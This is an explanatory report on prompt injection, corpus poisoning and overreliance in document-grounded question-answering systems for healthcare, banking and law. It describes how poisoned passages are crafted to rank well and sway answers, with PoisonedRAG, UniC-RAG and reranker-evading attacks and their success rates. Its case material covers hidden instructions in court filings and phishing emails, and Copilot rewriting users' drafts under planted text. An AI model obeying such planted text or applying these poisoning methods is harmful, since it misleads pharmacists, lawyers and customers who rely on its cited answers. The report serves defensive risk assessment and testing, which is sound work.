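# Prompt injection and overreliance in document-grounded question answering for regulated fields

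## How document-grounded answering works and where it fails

In grounded question answering, a language model answers a question from documents that the system supplies, usually with citations, rather than only from what it learned in training. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages in a collection of documents, the corpus, and the model writes an answer from them. Hospitals can apply the method to drug references and treatment guidelines, banks to internal policies and company filings, and law firms to statutes and case files. Editors can correct a document overnight and readers can check it, whereas what a model learned in training goes out of date and can't be traced to a page.

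The method also has two weaknesses that can affect the same answer. Text in a document can redirect or mislead the model, which is called prompt injection when the text contains hostile instructions. Readers may also not notice the error, and overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Prompt injection and overreliance matter more in regulated fields because errors can injure people or cost them money, professionals remain answerable for their decisions whatever the software produced, and organisations must keep records from which someone can reconstruct what happened. A pharmacist cannot pass responsibility for a dose to a search tool, and a company cannot easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot says. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in the risk list for language model applications published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project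 (OWASP), describes how Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information. To explain a wrong answer a year later, a hospital needs a record of the passages the model received as well as the answer it gave.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor has just prescribed fluconazole, an antifungal that strengthens warfarin's effect. A pharmacist asks the hospital's question-answering system whether the warfarin dose needs to change.

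Before the question was asked, the hospital had loaded its guidelines and the manufacturers' leaflets into the corpus, and software had split each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train encoders to give texts on similar subjects vectors that are close together. A passage about antifungals and bleeding therefore ends up near a question about them, even if the two share few words.

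The question goes through the same encoder. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the rest as two formulas. The first describes the search:

R(q, D) = the top k documents in D, ranked by σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

Here q is the question, D the corpus, Dᵢ one document in it, E the encoder, and σ a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The second describes the answer, y:

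y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

F is the language model and P is the system's standing instructions. The first formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true, who wrote it or whether it is still in force. Unless the builders add a filter for these, the system selects passages only by how closely they resemble the question. A forged leaflet on warfarin and fluconazole can score as well as the genuine one, and a forger who guesses how the pharmacist will word the question can make it score better.

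After retrieval, a program combines the standing instructions, the five or ten best passages, and the pharmacist's question into one prompt. The instructions tell the model to answer only from the passages, cite each one, and say when they do not settle the matter. The model might then write that the pharmacist should expect a stronger effect and arrange an early blood test, with a numbered link to the guideline beside the sentence.

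Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages: outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking (a second sorting of the candidates), context assembly, generation, and the response with any later correction. Attacks can occur at several stages, but research on them has concentrated on the start. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly present attacks, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, only 4 act at that point. These figures count papers, not real attacks, but they show that builders can expect little ready-made help with defences that act before retrieval.

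### One sequence of tokens

The pasted prompt reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model predicts the next token from all those before it, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. As a result, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

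Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw in how programs use databases. A website that builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed can end up running the visitor's text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats it as a value whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wanted a similar separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the post saying that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models' existing architecture.

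Part of the difficulty is that a model interprets data with the same machinery it uses for instructions. A treatment guideline consists largely of orders, such as "halve the dose", "repeat the test" or "stop the drug if bleeding occurs", and the pharmacist wants those orders in the answer. The model has to report them as information without carrying out an order that a stranger planted in the next sentence. It can distinguish the two only through what it learned in training.

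Developers try to strengthen that training. Chat systems put special markers around the system's instructions and the user's message, though the markers are also tokens. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the "instruction hierarchy", which teaches a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above third-party text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes ranking as "a preference, not a partition". Such training can lower the odds that a planted order works, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does.

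David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The privilege of the pharmacist's tool is the hospital's authority, because a stranger's claim reaches the reader under the hospital's name.

### Injection, misleading evidence and hallucination

The security firm Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Rijo. The public learned of it that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples. A day later Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", which stuck.

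Goodside's first example shows direct prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions are in the user's message or prompt. The prompt asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was a request to drop the translation and print a joke, and GPT-3 printed the joke. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. In a hospital, a user could try the same method to get confidential records. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this danger with a request for a list of patients who have a particular diagnosis.

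Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the hostile instructions sit in a document, web page or email that the model later reads. The attacker does not have to take part in the conversation, and the user who is deceived has typed nothing unusual. In one trial, text hidden from the user on an open web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was reading the page from the browser's sidebar. The paper also points out that anyone who can tamper with the files in a private document collection can attack a model in the same way. David C gives a milder example, in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs that orders the model to approve it. Goh and colleagues expect such instructions to reach hospitals in imported clinical notes and external documents.

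Misleading evidence is false or slanted content that contains no instructions for the model. For example, a notice in the corpus might say that the hospital canteen closes at nine when it closes at seven. The search step finds the notice, and the model answers nine and cites it, even though every component has worked as intended. Tran and colleagues also distinguish inserted documents that act as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. The distinction matters in practice because a guard, a separate classifier or model that screens text for prompt injection, has no instruction to detect in the canteen notice.

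If the canteen changed its hours and nobody deleted the old notice, an answer based on it is just as wrong as if someone had falsified the notice on purpose. The old notice is misleading evidence, but it is not a poisoned document. A poisoned document is one that someone wrote or altered to change the system's answers, whether through instructions or false content.

A model can hallucinate without an attacker or a bad document. OWASP uses the word for fabricated content that seems accurate, such as the non-existent court cases that ChatGPT has produced. If the corpus contained no canteen notice, a model might still answer "eight o'clock" because many canteens close then. OWASP's 2025 entry lists RAG first among its remedies for such errors. That is sensible advice, but while RAG reduces some fabrication, it also means that anyone who can write to the corpus could influence the model's answers.

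David C suggests keeping a log of the full prompt and answer. A tester can usually use it to tell injection, misleading evidence and hallucination apart. In an injection, the log contains instructions that the developer did not write, either in the user's message or in a passage. With misleading evidence, a passage contains the false claim, whereas with hallucination no passage supports it.

### Overreliance and automation bias

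Human-factors researchers studied overreliance on automation long before language models existed, often in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation, coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour automated advice over contradicting information. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed overreliance on automation as a form of misuse. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it. For example, a pharmacist may accept a wrong answer because the queue is long, with no contradicting information in view.

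OpenAI used the term overreliance in its documentation for GPT-4 in March 2023. Greshake and colleagues cited that documentation when they warned that if models name their sources, users might trust the models' accuracy too much. That August, OWASP published its first list of risks for language model applications. The ninth entry, *LLM09: Overreliance*, describes the danger as people or systems trusting erroneous information "without oversight or confirmation".

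OWASP's next edition, in November 2024, renamed the entry Misinformation and reduced overreliance to "a related issue", which it defined as excessive trust together with a failure to verify. This definition is broader than accepting a wrong output, because it also covers a clerk who never checks a tool whose answers happen to have been right so far.

The current list, from August 2026, has no entry called overreliance. Misinformation has moved up from ninth place to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, describes the entry as broader than the 2025 version, which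 dealt mostly with users who trust fluent text too much, because it also covers wrong outputs that trigger wrong actions in other software. For a tool that only answers a pharmacist's questions, the main concern is still that users will trust fluent text too much.

Prompt injection keeps first place in OWASP's ranking, though the evidence for its rank is mixed. For the first time, OWASP checked its practitioners' vote against 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the top. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but a low count is equally consistent with few attempted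 attacks or with successful attacks that nobody noticed. Unnoticed attacks are a serious possibility for document-grounded tools because their wrong answers look just like their right ones.

### From a poisoned document to a decision

A poisoned document causes harm only if the search step retrieves it, it changes the answer, and a reader acts on that answer. A forged leaflet may rank eleventh when the system takes ten passages, the model may follow the genuine guideline instead, or a pharmacist may remember the drug interaction and disregard the answer. Estimating the risk means assigning a probability to each step.

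Some official advice links prompt injection to overreliance. In its definition of overreliance, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists manipulation through prompt injection as one reason to check a model's output before trusting it, and adds that people may assume "the AI checked it" when it did not. Goh and colleagues consider human approval the final and most critical layer of protection for high-impact actions, such as changes to a clinical record. However, approval protects the patient only if the clinician notices when a proposed change is wrong.

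Designers add citations partly to help the clinician notice errors, but citations can also help a poisoned document at both the second and third steps. At the second step, the standing instructions require the model to answer from the passages and cite them. This rule restrains hallucination, but it can also push the model towards a forged claim. Suppose the model learned in training that fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, but the search returns only a forged leaflet that denies it. The model then has a document and page to cite for the false claim and nothing to cite for the true one.

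At the third step, the pharmacist sees a claim with a source beside it, in the same format as all the tool's sound answers. Greshake and colleagues observed that search chatbots could misstate the document they cited, or find sources to fit a planted claim, while still seeming plausible and well grounded. They expected the danger to grow where information is hard to verify, such as in a long document or a foreign language. They tested only systems, so the effect on readers' trust was a conjecture when they wrote.

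Opening the citation can reveal that the model has misstated a genuine source, because the claim will be missing from the page. But the forged leaflet contains exactly what the answer reports, so a pharmacist who finds the sentence there has confirmed only that the answer matches the leaflet, and may become more certain of a falsehood. To expose the forgery, the pharmacist would have to consult a source that the forger could not add to or edit.

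## Listing who can write the documents the system reads

A forged leaflet on warfarin can do harm only if the forger can get it into the corpus. Anyone who builds or approves a document-grounded system should therefore start by finding out who can add or change the text it reads. They can do this by making an inventory with one line per source, recording what the system reads, who can write to it, what a dishonest writer would gain, and who checks the text before the system indexes it.

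Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research on corpus poisoning generally assumes the attacker can write to the corpus, which is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. A hospital can learn from such research what a forged leaflet might do once in the corpus, but it has to work out for itself whether anyone could put one there.

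### Filling in the inventory

The list of sources should come from the running system as well as from its design documents, which may leave out connections that someone added later. One way to find these connections is to trace every passage in a week of logged prompts back to its origin. In a technical note for Brazilian courts, the country's National Justice Council (CNJ, 2026) names case documents, attachments, metadata, external documents, knowledge bases and the text that optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts from scans. Metadata and OCR text are easy to forget because people rarely read them.

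Besides the named author, anyone with editing rights to the folder can change a document, and so can the supplier whose feed delivers it. Regardless of the contract's wording, a supplier has write access if its updates enter the index without anyone opening them.

Recording what each writer would gain from planting text helps to set priorities. A stranger gains little by falsifying a hospital's parking policy, but a drug company could profit if an assistant recommended its product over a cheaper one. Writers with weak motives still belong on the list, because some people plant text out of curiosity or spite.

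The entry for checking should name a person or program and state what they look at. A committee that approves a guideline on screen has not checked the text that software extracts from the file, which can differ from what the committee saw. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a warning about invisible text in court filings, the Louisiana judge Schlegel wondered whether "our systems sometimes ingest one document while the judge reads another". A useful check compares the extracted text with the visible page, and someone has to repeat it at every update.

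The following table works through three invented systems. Its last column describes a plausible starting point, before anyone has added defences.

| System | Source | Who can write to it | What they could gain | Who checks it before indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital guideline assistant | The hospital's own guidelines | The guideline committee and anyone with editing rights | Concealment of a mistake, or favour for a supplier | The committee, which reads the visible page |
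| | Drug leaflets and a commercial drug database | Manufacturers, the database supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems | Sales, or access to many hospitals at once | A pharmacist at the first load, then often nobody |
| | Referral letters, if someone connects them | Other clinics and patients | Faster treatment or a particular drug | Nobody |
| Contract review tool | The contract under review | The counterparty and its lawyers | A harmful clause that the reviewer misses | Nobody, because the tool reads it on arrival |
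| | The firm's model clauses | The firm's lawyers | Little | A senior lawyer |
| Bank compliance assistant | Internal policies | Compliance staff | A looser rule for the writer's own department | The policy's owner |
| | Regulators' rules, through a supplier's feed | The regulator and the supplier | Little for either, but much for an intruder | Often nobody after the first load |
| | Customers' invoices and ownership papers | The customer under review | Approval of an account or payment | An analyst, perhaps after reading the tool's summary |
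| | Open web search | Anyone | A cleaner reputation, or damage to a rival | Nobody |

The contract tool is the most awkward case because any hostile text would be in the contract it has to review. The firm can't take away the counterparty's write access or leave the contract out of the prompt. The counterparty has a direct financial motive to plant text and can guess what the tool will look for. If the tool reads the whole contract, planted text doesn't have to outrank other passages in a search. The firm can still run a guard over incoming contracts, but it should assume that an interested party wrote them.

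A curated guideline library has few writers, and the hospital knows most of them. The main risk comes from updates and suppliers, and the hospital can reduce it by reviewing each change before adding it to the index. If a poisoned guideline gets through, it can mislead every pharmacist who asks about that drug until someone removes it, whereas a poisoned contract distorts only one review.

The bank's assistant reads the bank's policies, which resemble the hospital's library, its customer files, which resemble the contract, and pages from the open web. If one prompt contains a policy, a customer's invoice and a page from a web search, the web page can affect what the model writes about the policy. The bank could reasonably decide that questions about its own policies should never trigger a web search.

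### Hidden text in court filings

The clearest confirmed attacks so far come from court filings, partly because court files are public and judges explain their decisions. In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed documents in a Connecticut case, *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group*, with hidden instructions in white three-point type telling any AI model that read the filing to agree with it. Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the news site 404 Media downloaded the documents and found the text. A member of the court's staff had already noticed that the pages had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

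The instructions had no effect on any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the 6 August decision at length. The plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's AI systems and said later additions were a joke. Judge Walter Spader Jr. did not believe these explanations, especially because the plaintiff had hidden more text after the court warned against it. He withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required paper filings, which removes the machine-readable layer.

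Connecticut already had a rule requiring court filers to verify what their AI tools produce. Judge Spader observed that such a rule addresses unreliable output but doesn't cover someone who corrupts the input. The judge also extended the warning beyond pleadings to an opponent's disclosed documents, witness statements and expert reports, writing that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output". A law firm could use that list in its own inventory.

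Brazil has had more cases. In one, a statement of claim before a labour court in the state of Pará contained white text on a white background. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the text told any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, so its target was the opposing side's software. The judge imposed a penalty of 10% of the value of the claim, which OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, gives as about R$842,500. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court's own AI flagged the text. The defendant had defaulted, so there is no defence on file to show whether the trick would have worked.

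The practice then reached Brazil's highest courts. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that in the Supreme Court's first such case, a lawyer admitted the strategy and blamed "anguish", while Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to write votes. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) put the lawyer's fine at R$5,000. In November, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that the Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. These cases show that people with a stake in the answer do plant instructions in real documents, though hidden text is not known to have changed a ruling in any of them.

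### Hidden text in emails

Anyone with an email account can write text that a mailbox-reading assistant may process. On 7 October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant in the same message. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. The email offered a password-protected attachment and contained a hidden prompt injection that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

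Barracuda also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. In a bank or a hospital's finance office, the employee would see that task in the assistant's summary, without the signs that might have made the original email look suspicious. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, so the report is good evidence that criminals are trying the method, but not of how often it succeeds.

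### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Security researchers have gone further than the known attackers, using hidden text to change the output of widely used products. heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes an early Guardian test that used a made-up web page reviewing a camera. ChatGPT gave a wholly positive assessment when hidden text on the page included an instruction to do so, even though the visible reviews were negative. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no affected customers.

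A flaw in Copilot for Word has proved harder to fix. Håkon Måløy showed in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter a user's draft and copy the instructions into it. In Måløy's example, an employee drafts a financial report using a market analysis from a compromised website, and Copilot changes the report's internal figures. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing happens without the original analysis.

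Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft's first fix blocked the original wording by 9 April, but Måløy reproduced the attack that day with a different task. In July, Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and a day later Måløy succeeded again on GPT-5.6. The attack still worked on 28 July, when Måløy published an account of it that left out the exact prompts. This was a demonstration under a researcher's control, but its repeated success after two fixes suggests that an organisation shouldn't rely on the next model upgrade to solve the problem.

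The Word flaw also makes it harder to list who wrote a document. A bank might list an internal report as the work of a trusted analyst, although part of its text came from a website through Copilot. The column for writers therefore has to cover the material colleagues draft from, at least when they draft with an AI tool.

### Thirteen words in a search snippet

The open web has the most possible writers, but a writer still has to get text onto a page that the system will read. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in deep-research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a cited report from the results. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the researchers found that an attacker may not need to, because searches on the same topic keep returning the same few pages, many of them on sites such as Reddit where anyone can post.

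The study ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses retrieved, and one YouTube video appeared for all 11 versions of a question comparing vacuum cleaners. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

For the attack, the researchers picked the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for a topic. Software between the system and the search engine added about 13 words to the page's snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words shown with a search result. The added words were misleading evidence that praised an invented product, company or restaurant. The software left the live web unchanged and altered the snippet only when the search engine had already returned the chosen page.

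If E is the event that the agent receives the altered snippet and M the event that its report mentions the invented name, then

Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E)

because no report mentioned the name without the snippet. The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% is the last term, the rate once the snippet has been retrieved. The rate over all runs was lower.

| System | Agent received the snippet | Report mentioned the name, once received | Report mentioned the name, all runs |
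|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Longer text in a longer page worked about as well. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of reports mentioned the name when the system had received that text. The topic mattered more: STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the snippet, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the attacker had almost nowhere to plant text, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly.

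Less common medical questions were more exposed. The researchers took 460 questions about poorly evidenced supplements from online forums and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, 10% of the total. The researchers added this test after moderators of the Reddit forum r/biohackers reported similar manipulation. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* describes how the moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy, accusing sellers of posting there to influence chatbots' answers.

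The tests of defences had mixed results. Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack through those sites and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score leaves out much of what readers lose without community advice. That loss may matter to someone choosing a restaurant, but a bank's compliance assistant probably doesn't need advice from sites such as Reddit.

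Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, failed because the planted snippets were more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would have removed real comments and kept the planted ones. Comparing reports with clean versions didn't help either, since a poisoned report resembled its own clean version more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. The researchers calculated that screening every result with a second language model would increase model calls by 33% to 61%, but they did not test how many planted snippets it would catch.

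User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers counted these citations but did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. A buyer can make the same count on a product's answers before approving its web search.

None of these percentages applies to a closed guideline library, where strangers can't post comments. They become relevant when someone turns on web search to fill gaps in the library, which adds a source to the inventory that anyone can write to.

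### Attacks that nobody counts

Most known cases are attacks that left evidence. White text creates a gap on the page, and software can search a file for it. A false dose in a supplier's update or a slanted forum comment has no such mark. If an attacker removes the text after it has changed an answer, investigators may have nothing to examine.

The count also depends on whether anyone scans the filings. The STJ's *Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia* (2026), minutes of an August meeting at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, record that the court was using its AI hardware to analyse prompt injection three months before the news of the 40 filings. A court that received as many but never scanned them would report none. For the same reason, a hospital that has recorded no incidents can't conclude that its corpus is free of injected prompts.

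The hospital can at least make it possible to discover hidden text later by keeping a dated copy of the text it extracted from every document, including versions it has since replaced. When a new method of hiding text becomes known, the hospital can search the old copies, then use the prompt logs to find out which answers used the affected passages and who received them.

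## Tracing how a poisoned document changes an answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned document must meet to change an answer. A tester can check each one separately.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

The retrieval condition is that the poisoned text ranks among the k passages that the search returns for the target question. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with X for the poisoned text and a for the attacker's answer:

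X ∈ R(q, D ∪ {X})

F(q, {X}, P) = a

In the second line, X is the only passage the model receives. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a text works alone, it is more likely to work alongside others.

The two conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question resembles it closely but contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts. A language model wrote the first part, about 30 words of ordinary prose stating the false answer. The second part made the whole text resemble the question. If the attacker didn't know which encoder the system used, the second part was a copy of the question.

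They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. For each question, the search returned five passages to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials that succeed, which here means that the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. The table compares the full attack with simpler ones on the same questions.

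| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Strings tuned to sway a model, but not to rank well | 0% | 2% |
| The question inside an order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by a false statement | 96% | 97% |

The attacks in the first two rows each fail one condition, and almost none succeeded. The false statement alone should worry a hospital more, because it worked on 69% of questions even though nobody had tuned it for the search step. A false claim about the right subject is often similar enough to the question for the search step to retrieve it, so an attacker may not need any technical skill.

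Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) was 48% with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of these questions correctly, so the genuine passages were not always much help.

### A worked example of retrieval

Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier example asks whether a warfarin dose needs to change when a patient starts fluconazole. The corpus has five relevant passages, and the system retrieves the three with the highest scores. Someone then adds a forged leaflet to the corpus. The scores in this table are invented.

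| Passage | What it tells the reader | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged leaflet | The two drugs do not interact | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| Hospital guideline on antifungals | Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| Fluconazole leaflet | Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect | 0.81 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital guideline on blood tests | Test early after starting an interacting drug | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |
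| Warfarin leaflet on starting doses | Nothing about fluconazole | 0.69 | 4 | 5 |
| Fluconazole doses in kidney disease | Nothing about warfarin | 0.58 | 5 | 6 |

Before the change, the model receives two passages that describe the interaction and a guideline on the blood tests needed to manage it. Afterwards, it still receives the two descriptions, but a forged passage denying the interaction has pushed the guideline to fourth place, so the model no longer receives it. Even if the model ignores the forgery, its answer may now leave out the early blood test without stating anything false.

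Any score above 0.77 would have put the forged leaflet in the prompt, even if it hadn't ranked first. A second forgery scoring 0.86 would also push out the fluconazole leaflet, leaving one genuine passage and two forged ones.

Retrieving five passages would bring the blood-test guideline back into the results. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell once the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. But extra passages help only if they are relevant to the question, and in this example the next-ranked passage doesn't mention fluconazole.

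### Later tests under more realistic conditions

PoisonedRAG's main reported success rates were 97%, 99% and 91% on three standard question sets. Later researchers found that it often did much worse in more realistic systems. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded the corpus with more texts containing the correct answers. In their set-up, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions from the Natural Questions set before this change and 11% after it. The extra texts displaced some of the poisoned passages from the retrieved results and contradicted those that remained. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed so that each poisoned text works by itself, fell less, from 88% to 50%.

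*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes the enlarged corpora as closer to actual deployments. That is probably true for common questions. But a hospital may have a dozen passages on warfarin and antifungals and only one on a rarely used drug, so a forged passage about the rare drug would compete with only one genuine passage.

Document processing can also weaken an attack. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that many earlier tests used documents too short to need splitting, whereas a real system may split a poisoned text and separate the false claim from the words that made it rank well. They found that slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's effectiveness. Zou and colleagues had seen a smaller drop, from 97% to 87%.

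Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested splitting documents into fragments with a reranker, a model that reads the question with each candidate passage and re-sorts the candidates. With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The reranker gave higher ranks to coherent passages that answered the question outright, which a fragment seldom does. To measure the damage from splitting, they divided the similarity score of a document's best fragment by the score of the whole document. With 128-character fragments, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, while rerankers reliably promoted a passage only when its ratio was about 0.70 or higher.

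However, even the largest fragments tested were only 512 characters, or about 80 words, and at that size the median was already around 0.71. A hospital that splits its guidelines into passages of a few hundred words would usually leave a short forgery whole, so it shouldn't count on splitting for protection.

Both groups then designed attacks for these conditions. Nie and colleagues wrote texts in which each fragment could stand alone as an answer, and tuned them against a stand-in reranker as well as the first search. Their attack succeeded in 92% of trials in the full system, compared with 14% for a version tuned only for the first search. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write poisoned texts that survive splitting and rewording. Their attack was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing false answers, although the attacker knew nothing about the target system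 and couldn't send it questions.

Attackers also don't need several texts for every question. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grouped up to 2,000 varied questions by similarity and tuned one text for each group to resemble all its questions. Adding 100 of these texts to a corpus of millions changed the answers to more than 90% of the questions. The attack assumes the attacker knows the encoder. It also produces the same kind of response to every question, such as a refusal or a harmful link, so it wouldn't give each drug its own false dose. Defences against such broad attacks are scarce. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey dealt with unknown future questions or unknown records in the corpus, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers.

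A hospital that tries only the original PoisonedRAG attack could therefore get a reassuring score and still be vulnerable. Its testers should record the poisoned passage's rank before and after reranking, as well as the final answer. If the passage never reached the prompt, the test shows only that this wording did not rank high enough. Testers can then insert the passage into the prompt by hand to see whether it changes the model's answer.

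### Following orders and trusting sources

A poisoned passage in the prompt can change the answer in two ways. It can contain hidden instructions that the model follows, or misleading evidence that the model uses because it has been told to answer from its sources. In the second case, a model that repeats the forged leaflet's claim with a correct citation is following the hospital's instructions.

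Neither false statements nor instructions are always more effective. In Zou and colleagues' main test, false statements succeeded 97% of the time and instructions 62%, partly because the search retrieved more of the false statements. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, instructions tuned for the search step succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 64% for false statements tuned in the same way. After the researchers added more correct texts, the two were almost equal, at 14% and 15%.

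The difference matters more for defence, because training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't help against a false statement, and training it to stay closer to its sources could make the problem worse.

Testers commonly check a grounded answer by asking whether the cited passage supports each sentence. An answer that accurately repeats the forged leaflet passes this check, so testers need a correct answer from outside the corpus to detect the error.

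### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model also has knowledge from its training, which might protect it against a false passage. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024) measured how well this knowledge protected four models from 2024. The study used 1,350 yes-or-no questions and 1,050 open ones from BioASQ, a collection written by biomedical experts. Each model answered with no context, with correct extracts from research abstracts, and with extracts that a language model had rewritten to support a wrong answer.

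| Model | No context | Correct context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 65% | 80% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 79% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 58% | 80% | 17% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54% | 78% | 16% |

The percentages are shares of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of question. Correct context nearly erased the differences between the models, and false context brought every model below 20%. Llama scored highest without context but did no better than the others with false context. On the yes-or-no questions, it answered 86% correctly without context but only about 5% with false extracts that another copy of Llama had written.

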